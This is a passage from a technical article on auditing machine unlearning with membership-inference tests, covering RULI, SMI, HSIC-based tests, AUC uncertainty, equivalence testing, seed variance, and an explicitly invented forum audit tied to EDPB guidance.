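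Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, which suggests that an attack that takes little compute might be enough for choosing between them. However, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, which covers audits with fixed records and audits with a fixed model, found that the choice of attack changed the ranking.

Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 texts to be unlearned, which were random strings, invented private details and false answers. The per-record test's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher on the private details and false answers throughout unlearning. On the random strings, one unlearning method sharply reduced the test's accuracy after two passes, but further passes pushed the losses too high and made the strings easy to identify again.

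The researchers then tried dropping each string from the unlearning once its loss reached the average for models that had never seen it. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the remaining strings kept raising the losses of those already dropped.

### Two kinds of model that never saw the record

In the PaLM 2 experiment, the models that had never seen the 300 texts had not gone through an unlearning run either. The attack could therefore have succeeded partly by detecting side effects of unlearning, which may occur even when a model retains no memory of the texts.

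*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* introduces a framework called RULI that separates these effects. Among models that never trained on a given record, it distinguishes those that unlearned other records from those that never went through unlearning. The paper uses 90 reference models to plot the scores from both kinds of model for 12 CIFAR-10 pictures from one class. The two distributions differed for every picture with three approximate unlearning methods, but looked similar with retraining. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because unlearning some records changes parameters that also affect the scores of others.

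RULI therefore uses two tests. Its privacy test compares a record's scores on models that unlearned it with its scores on models that unlearned only other records. This shows whether someone who has only the released model could tell that the record was once in the training data. Its removal test, which the paper calls an efficacy test, compares the record's scores on models that unlearned it with its scores on models that were trained without it and never went through unlearning. Only the removal test matches the definition of unlearning.

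The two can give opposite results. In the table below, the losses on the former user's post again have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Average loss on retrained models | After unlearning only other posts | After unlearning her post | Accuracy of privacy test | Accuracy of removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 50% | 77% |
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 77% | 50% |

In the first row, an outsider can't tell that the forum trained on her post, but the model behaves differently on it than a retrained model would. In the second, the model behaves on her post exactly as a retrained model would, but an outsider can pick it out because the unlearning run raised the losses on posts the model had never seen. An ordinary membership test resembles the privacy test because it compares forget and comparison posts on the unlearned model. Even with perfectly matched posts, it would pass the first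 deletion and fail the second.

This choice also affects how to interpret older results. Hayes and colleagues describe taking the scores for never-seen records from retrained models, but in their image experiment they appear to have taken them from models that had unlearned other pictures.

### What the two tests found

The table gives the RULI results for two unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The sparse method pushes many of the network's weights towards zero while fine-tuning on the retain set.

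| Method | Privacy: accuracy | Privacy: TPR at 1% FPR | Removal: accuracy | Removal: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 54.4% | 1.4% | 81.1% | 23.3% |
| SCRUB | 65.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 8.8% |

The sparse method is better at hiding which pictures the model trained on, but SCRUB comes closer to retraining. A developer who looked only at the privacy test would choose the sparse method, even though it is further from correct deletion.

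These figures are for pictures that ordinary models memorise strongly, which are rare. In a preliminary test on 25,000 pictures, the attack confidently identified only 627, and for 16,586 it did no better than a coin flip. A random forget set therefore contains few strongly memorised records. On SCRUB, the choice of records affected the TPR more than the choice of attack. Switching to strongly memorised pictures while keeping the attack of Hayes and colleagues raised the TPR from 1.1% to 8.6%, whereas changing only the attack raised it to 1.7%.

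Selecting unusual records could have created a new mismatch. Each picture has its own reference scores, but the TPR at 1% FPR still pools results across pictures, taking true positives from one group and false positives from another. The researchers therefore ran a blind classifier on the unlearned and never-trained groups. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.0%, compared with 51.3% for randomly selected pictures. With 250 pictures in each group, both results are consistent with chance.

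The framework also works on small language models. After fine-tuned models had unlearned seven-token sequences, the privacy test reached a true positive rate of up to 54% at a 1% false positive rate, and the removal test was correct up to 90% of the time.

### Estimating how much of the forget set looks unseen

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that a failed membership attack doesn't show that a model has forgotten. The attacker learns to distinguish training records from unseen ones, then classifies unlearned records, which may resemble neither. The sparse method fits this argument because it nearly defeats the privacy test but is easy to distinguish from retraining.

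Their proof gives only an upper limit on the attacker's error, so it doesn't support their claim that the error is unavoidable. The limit contains an extra term, √(D/2), where D is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the density of the attacker's training data and that of the unlearned records. This term raises the limit, which allows a larger error but doesn't show that one occurs. The term is also positive after perfect retraining, when unlearned records do resemble unseen ones, because the attacker's training data still includes members. If the largest ratio exceeds about 7.4, the term exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, and the limit is uninformative.

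As an alternative, Sun and colleagues treat the model's features for the forget set as a mixture:

forget set ≈ (1 − ρ) × members + ρ × non-members

They estimate ρ, the share of the forget set that looks unseen. In the simplest version, ρ is how far the forget set's average lies along the line from the members' average to the non-members'. If the averages are 0 for members, 10 for non-members and 9 for the forget set, ρ is 0.9. Their preferred version compares the distributions in more detail with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records' features are.

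This requires some forget records to look trained on and the rest to look unseen. A method that moves every record halfway between the two doesn't meet this requirement. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, and report that deliberately manipulated inputs gave a ρ far above 10. Their published formula restricts ρ to between 0 and 1, so the preferred version would give 1 here, which means complete forgetting.

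Even without manipulation, the estimate is biased. It should be 100% for a fully retrained model, but the preferred version gave 90% to 94% and a simpler version gave 78% to 91%. The estimate also depends heavily on the kernel's width. For one set of retrained CIFAR-100 models, reducing the width to a quarter of its default lowered the estimate from 90% to 24%. In the same setting, SCRUB scored 76% at the default width, which is hard to interpret without knowing that retraining scored 90%.

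The method takes about four seconds, while training one reference model took 41 minutes. But it needs at least 20 records per class, so the former user's three posts would be too few. It also needs a comparison set, and any shift between that set and the forget set changes ρ.

### Testing for dependence within the forget set

In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose another test that needs no retrained models. They reason that records used in the same training run leave a shared imprint on the model, so its internal activations for one half of a training set should depend on those for the other half. They measure this dependence with HSIC, a statistic for paired measurements. An auditor calculates HSIC for the forget set, known training records and known unseen records, then checks whether the forget set's result is more like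 that of the training records or the unseen ones.

The difficulty is that the records in the two halves have no natural pairing. The procedure shuffles one half at random before each calculation, and statisticians normally use such shuffling to find out what HSIC looks like *without* dependence. With the kernel used here, its average over all shufflings is approximately

(1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)/n,

where n is the number of records in each half, and k₁ and k₂ are the average similarities between activations within each half. Nothing in this formula connects the two halves. The test therefore mainly measures how spread out the activations are. The paper's theoretical argument has a related gap. It divides the supposed dependence into four terms and cancels two because the halves are independent draws, but the other two should cancel for the same reason.

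The test can still work if training spreads activations out, for instance by moving pictures of different classes apart. Using sets of 1,000 pictures and fully retrained models, Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on CIFAR-100 for one type of network. For a simpler network, the scores on two datasets were 0.62 and 0.66, below the 0.67 that calling every set a training set would normally score.

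On unlearned models, the test's results conflict with other evidence. One unlearning method trains the model to give forget pictures random labels. The test classified 84% of this model's forget subsets as unseen, close to the 87% for a retrained model. But its accuracy suggests that it kept much of what it had learned from the forget pictures. It still labelled 98.6% of them correctly, almost the same as the 98.8% for retained pictures, while the retrained model labelled only 93.3% of the forget pictures correctly.

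A mismatched forget set could also mislead the test. If the former users' posts were all about beekeeping, the model's activations on them would probably be more similar to one another than its activations on posts about mixed subjects. This would lower the statistic and make the posts look unseen, even if the model had memorized them.

### Costs and limits of per-record tests

Per-record tests avoid that problem but need many training runs. RULI reduces the number by using each run for many records and rotating their roles, so that 90 runs supply about 30 scores per record in each role. The forum could afford 90 short fine-tuning runs, but training a model the size of Olmo 3 90 times would cost about $250 million at the price given earlier.

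Smaller models would need less compute, but curves fitted to them can't be used to judge a larger one. They may not even apply to the same model with different unlearning settings. In one RULI experiment on CIFAR-100, using one fewer unlearning step raised the TPR at 1% FPR to 24.5%.

Chance also limits what the test can show about one person. Hayes and colleagues unlearned the same picture in 100 models that differed only in the order of their training batches. The average membership probability was above 0.9, but in ten of the models the test still wrongly classified the picture as never seen.

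The forum must also treat the former user's three posts as a group when it builds the reference models, because training on one post helps a model predict the others. It should train each reference model on all three posts and then unlearn them together, or leave out all three.

A record's exposure also depends on the other records. Hayes and colleagues found that unlearning with either of the two best methods they tested raised the membership probability of more than half of the retained pictures. With another method, the share was nearly 70%. The forum's next deletion may therefore expose users who didn't request one, and the forum would need new reference runs to check.

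## State the uncertainty and report the audit

An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.53 may remember part of the forget set, or the auditor may have drawn an unlucky sample of records. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the standard error that separates these possibilities:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

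A is the true AUC, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of forget and comparison records. Q₁ is the chance that two random forget records both score above a random comparison record, and Q₂ is the chance that one forget record scores above two comparison records. If both groups' scores have the same distribution, A is 1/2 and Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1/3, so the formula becomes

SE = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)].

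With 200 forget and 300 comparison records, the standard error of the AUC is √(501/720,000), or 0.026, so a 95% interval extends about 0.05 either side of the AUC. Gulati and Wunder used sets of this size, and the interval is about as wide as their acceptance band of 0.45 to 0.55. Even if the true AUC is exactly 0.5, a single run has a 6% chance of falling outside the band. With three independent runs, the chance that at least one falls outside is 16%, so a perfect deletion can fail a rule that requires every run to pass. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many records in each set.

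The formula assumes independent records, but one user's posts resemble one another. If each user wrote k posts whose scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 20 posts per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, which makes the standard error 1.7 times as large. It is safer to resample whole users at random many times, recalculate the AUC each time, and use the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty.

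### What more seeds add

Averaging over several runs reduces the uncertainty less if the runs share records. When the AUC is near 0.5, its squared standard error is about 1/(12n₁) + 1/(12n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of forget and comparison records. Averaging reduces only the terms whose records change between runs. The table shows the effect for three runs with 200 forget and 300 comparison records, assuming that the training seed hardly affects the AUC.

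| What changes between runs | Standard error of the average AUC |
|---|---|
| Only the training seed | 0.026 |
| The seed and the forget records | 0.020 |
| The seed and both sets of records | 0.015 |

Close agreement between runs can make a result look more certain than it is. On ArxivMIA with Llama, the retrained models' AUCs had a standard deviation of only 0.003 across Gulati and Wunder's three seeds, far below the sampling error of a single run.

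Developers often train one model and run the unlearning method on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show why this is not enough. With I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

(1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J),

where σ²_train is the variance between trained models and σ²_unlearn the variance between unlearning runs on the same model. Increasing J leaves the first term untouched.

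Lanyon and colleagues estimated both terms for image classifiers trained with 75 seeds, running unlearning ten times on each trained model. One method they tested, UNSIR, uses noise to make a network misclassify the deleted class and then repairs the network. Its accuracy on that class had an average variance of 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. Ten unlearning runs on one trained model would therefore give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, whereas one run on each of ten trained models would give 2.5. Selective synaptic dampening involves no randomness, so repeated runs on one model would give identical results, but its accuracy on the deleted class had a standard deviation of about 21 points across trained models.

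These are accuracies, not membership AUCs, but the variance formula applies to both. Repeating the training is also practical for small fine-tuned models. One run of Llama-3.2-1B on the TOFU benchmark took Lanyon and colleagues about ten minutes. More seeds make a claim about the method more reliable, but a claim about the one model the forum releases still depends on that model's own result.

### Why "not significantly different" is not "equal"

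An ordinary significance test assumes that the AUC is 0.5 and rejects that assumption only if the data provide enough evidence against it. A developer could therefore pass by testing too few records to detect a difference. With 20 forget and 30 comparison records, an observed AUC of 0.65 is not significantly different from 0.5 (p = 0.08). With 200 and 300 records, the test would still miss a true AUC of 0.54 about two times in three.

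*SALMUBench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark for models that process images and text, compares the unlearned model with a clean one and wrongly treats a non-significant result as "indicating the models are statistically equivalent". Overlapping confidence intervals don't establish equality either, as *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes about its own results. Two methods' intervals can overlap even if one method does slightly worse on every deletion request.

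A very sensitive test has the opposite problem, because it can reject correctly retrained models. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), a test for differences between models rejected some that had been correctly retrained on the retained data but with a different batch size and half as many steps. The paper proposes testing instead whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. This is a weak requirement, because a model can meet it and still keep much of what it learned from the data it was meant to forget.

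Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the AUC differs meaningfully from 0.5 unless the data show otherwise. The auditor fixes a margin in advance, such as 0.05 either side of 0.5, and runs two one-sided tests. One must reject an AUC of 0.45 or less, and the other must reject an AUC of 0.55 or more. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval, AUC ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between 0.45 and 0.55.

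Suppose the AUC is 0.52. With 200 records in one set and 300 in the other, the interval runs from 0.477 to 0.563, so the test fails. With 1,000 records in each set, the interval runs from 0.499 to 0.541, so the test passes. The next table gives the chance of passing for sets of equal size, assuming independent records.

| Records in each set | If the true AUC is 0.50 | If the true AUC is 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
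| 181 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 300 | 37% | 26% |
| 570 | 80% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 75% |
| 2,000 | over 99% | 95% |

With fewer than 181 records in each set, the interval is wider than the band, so the test can't pass whatever the AUC. A reasonable chance of passing requires about 570 records per set, or about 3,600 if the margin is 0.02 instead of 0.05. Choosing the margin means judging how much remaining memory is tolerable. In the normal model, a margin of 0.05 allows 0.18 standard deviations.

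If a retrained model is available, the margin should apply to the difference between the two models' AUCs. Both models score the same records, so part of the sampling error cancels. If the two AUCs have equal standard errors (SE) and a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is SE × √(2(1 − r)), which is smaller than SE when r is above 0.5.

Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove a difference. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether unlearning had returned language models to their state before fine-tuning, using a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. No measure passed. For English plot structure, the average had fallen from 0.98 to 0.79, almost twice the margin. But for Dutch narrative voice it had fallen only from 1.0 to 0.979, well within the margin, so that measure probably failed because the sample was small and variable.

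Passing an equivalence test is informative only about the models it compares. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) used equivalence tests to compare three variants of one unlearning method on CIFAR-10. The variants were equivalent in how much of the deleted class an observer could recover from the network's internal features, but all three were about 52 percentage points above the retrained model on this measure.

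### When a good ranking finds the wrong records

The AUC also doesn't show how far to trust an accusation against a single record. Suppose a detector finds 90% of deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and there is one deleted record for every 100 others. Among 10,100 records, it flags 90 of the 100 deleted ones and 100 of the 10,000 others. Its precision, the share of flagged records that really are deleted, is 90/190, or 47%. In general,

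precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of deleted records, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The AUC doesn't depend on π, so it stays the same however rare the deleted records are.

Gulati and Wunder projected the precision of their two best detectors of deleted records, which compare the models before and after a deletion. The AUCs were between 0.9936 and 0.9999, but the projected precision at one deleted record per 100 others was only 0.365 to 0.793. For example, a detector that flags 187 of 200 deleted records and 13 of 800 retained ones would have a precision of 94% in that test, but only 37% with one deleted record per 100 retained ones.

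These are projections, and the size of the test limits them. When a detector produced no false positives, Gulati and Wunder counted one, since a finite sample can't show that the false positive rate is zero. With 600 to 800 retained records, even a flawless detector would get a projected precision of only 0.86 to 0.89.

The same arithmetic applies to membership attacks. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) included the ratio of non-members to members in a limit on precision, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that even the TPR at a low FPR ignores how rare members usually are. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tested the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues and found 100% precision with the threshold tuned on the target model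 itself. With the threshold set on other models and members making up at most 10% of the records, precision often fell well below the level needed for a confident claim about one person.

A mismatched comparison set makes this worse. Duan and colleagues found false-positive rates as high as 10.3% where 1% was intended. At 10.3%, the detector with a TPR of 90% would have a precision of 8% instead of 47%.

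### An invented audit

All figures in this example are invented. Fifty former users ask the forum to delete 1,000 posts. The forum wants to know whether its quick unlearning method is good enough for future requests, so for this batch only, it compares the method with retraining. It trains three original models with different seeds, unlearns the posts from each, and retrains three models without the posts.

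Before calculating any scores, the auditor writes down the plan. The attack will use the loss, the unlearned models' average AUC must be within 0.05 of the retrained models', and perplexity may rise by at most 10%. The plan also lets the auditor enlarge the comparison set once and repeat the test if the first result is unclear. Because a second attempt gives the method another opportunity to pass by chance, each attempt uses a 95% interval instead of a 90% one.

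| | 1,000 later posts | 300 omitted posts | 1,200 omitted posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind AUC | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| AUC of original models | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| AUC of retrained models | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| AUC of unlearned models | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Standard error of the difference | not calculated | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| 95% interval for unlearned minus retrained | not calculated | −0.03 to 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
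| Outcome | comparison set rejected | no verdict | within the margin |

The first comparison set contains posts fifty other users wrote after the fine-tuning run. The blind classifier can tell them from the deleted posts, partly by the name of a product launched after the run, and tests on the retrained models confirm that the difference affects the loss. Weighting would leave an effective sample of only about 300 posts, so the auditor looks for a better set.

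The forum's logs show that a technical fault kept 300 posts by 15 users, from the same years as the deleted posts, out of training. When the auditor shuffles the labels user by user, a quarter of the shuffles give a blind AUC of 0.54 or more, so there is no clear sign of a shift. The retrained models' AUC is close to 0.5, and the original models' AUC shows that the attack can detect these records.

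The right outcome here is **no verdict**, even though the unlearned models' AUC of 0.53 looks like a pass. The interval for the difference contains both zero and values above 0.05, so the data are consistent with a correct deletion and with one that leaves too much memory of the deleted data. The sample is too small to support reporting either a pass or a failure.

A further search shows that the fault affected 45 more users, which brings the set to 1,200 posts by 60 users. The auditor repeats the blind test and the retrained check on the larger set, and the whole interval is now within the margin.

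The remaining checks are for damage. Unlearning raised the average loss on the deleted posts by 0.77, compared with 0.80 for retraining. Perplexity rose by 6% on the retained posts and 4% on held-out text. Each of the three unlearned models meets these limits. If only some had, Gulati and Wunder would call the result inconclusive. The method therefore passes for this batch of posts, against the loss attack, at a margin of 0.05.

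### What data protection authorities ask for

Article 17, the right to erasure, requires an organisation to erase a person's data "without undue delay" when one of the listed grounds applies. It doesn't mention trained models or, as Gulati and Wunder point out, define how to test a model for the data's remaining influence. In his expert report, Shrishak interprets erasure as covering the stored training data and its influence on the model, but the report doesn't necessarily represent the EDPB's official position.

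The EDPB (2024) gives its own view in Opinion 28/2024, which advises national authorities on when they may treat a model as anonymous. This is a different question from whether one deletion worked, but answering it relies on similar tests. The EDPB considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so authorities have to assess each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining training data about *any* person from it, by means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant.

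The invented audit's verdict can't establish a claim about every person, because a few posts can be fully exposed without changing the average AUC much. An auditor who wants to support such a claim also has to report results for each user.

The EDPB says in its opinion that authorities should consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of an organisation's tests. It lists membership inference, reconstruction and the regurgitation of training data among the attacks to test, and warns that passing is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. A public model may need more testing than one that only employees can use. The opinion sets no AUC threshold and doesn't specify how to choose comparison records.

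It does ask for documentation of who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, together with the results. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the organisation has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. For a membership test of unlearning, a reader needs at least the following:

- **Both sets of records:** their sources and dates, the number of records and of people, and how the auditor chose them.
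- **Filters:** every filter on either set, in order, including any removal of overlapping text.
- **Blind score:** the result on the final sets, the techniques tried, and any comparison sets that the auditor rejected.
- **Retrained model:** its AUC on the same records, or a plain statement that nobody retrained.
- **Attack:** the score, which direction indicates membership, and the result on the original model. If the report accuses individual records, it also needs the false-positive rate and the assumed share of members.
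- **Intervals:** how the auditor calculated them, whether by record or by person, and the margin with the date on which the auditor fixed it.
- **Seeds:** the number of training and unlearning runs, which records changed between them, and the result of each run.
- **Model access:** whether the auditor had only the released model's outputs, both the old and new models, or their parameters too. Gulati and Wunder's two best detectors needed both models, so a failure to find deleted records from the released model alone is weaker evidence.
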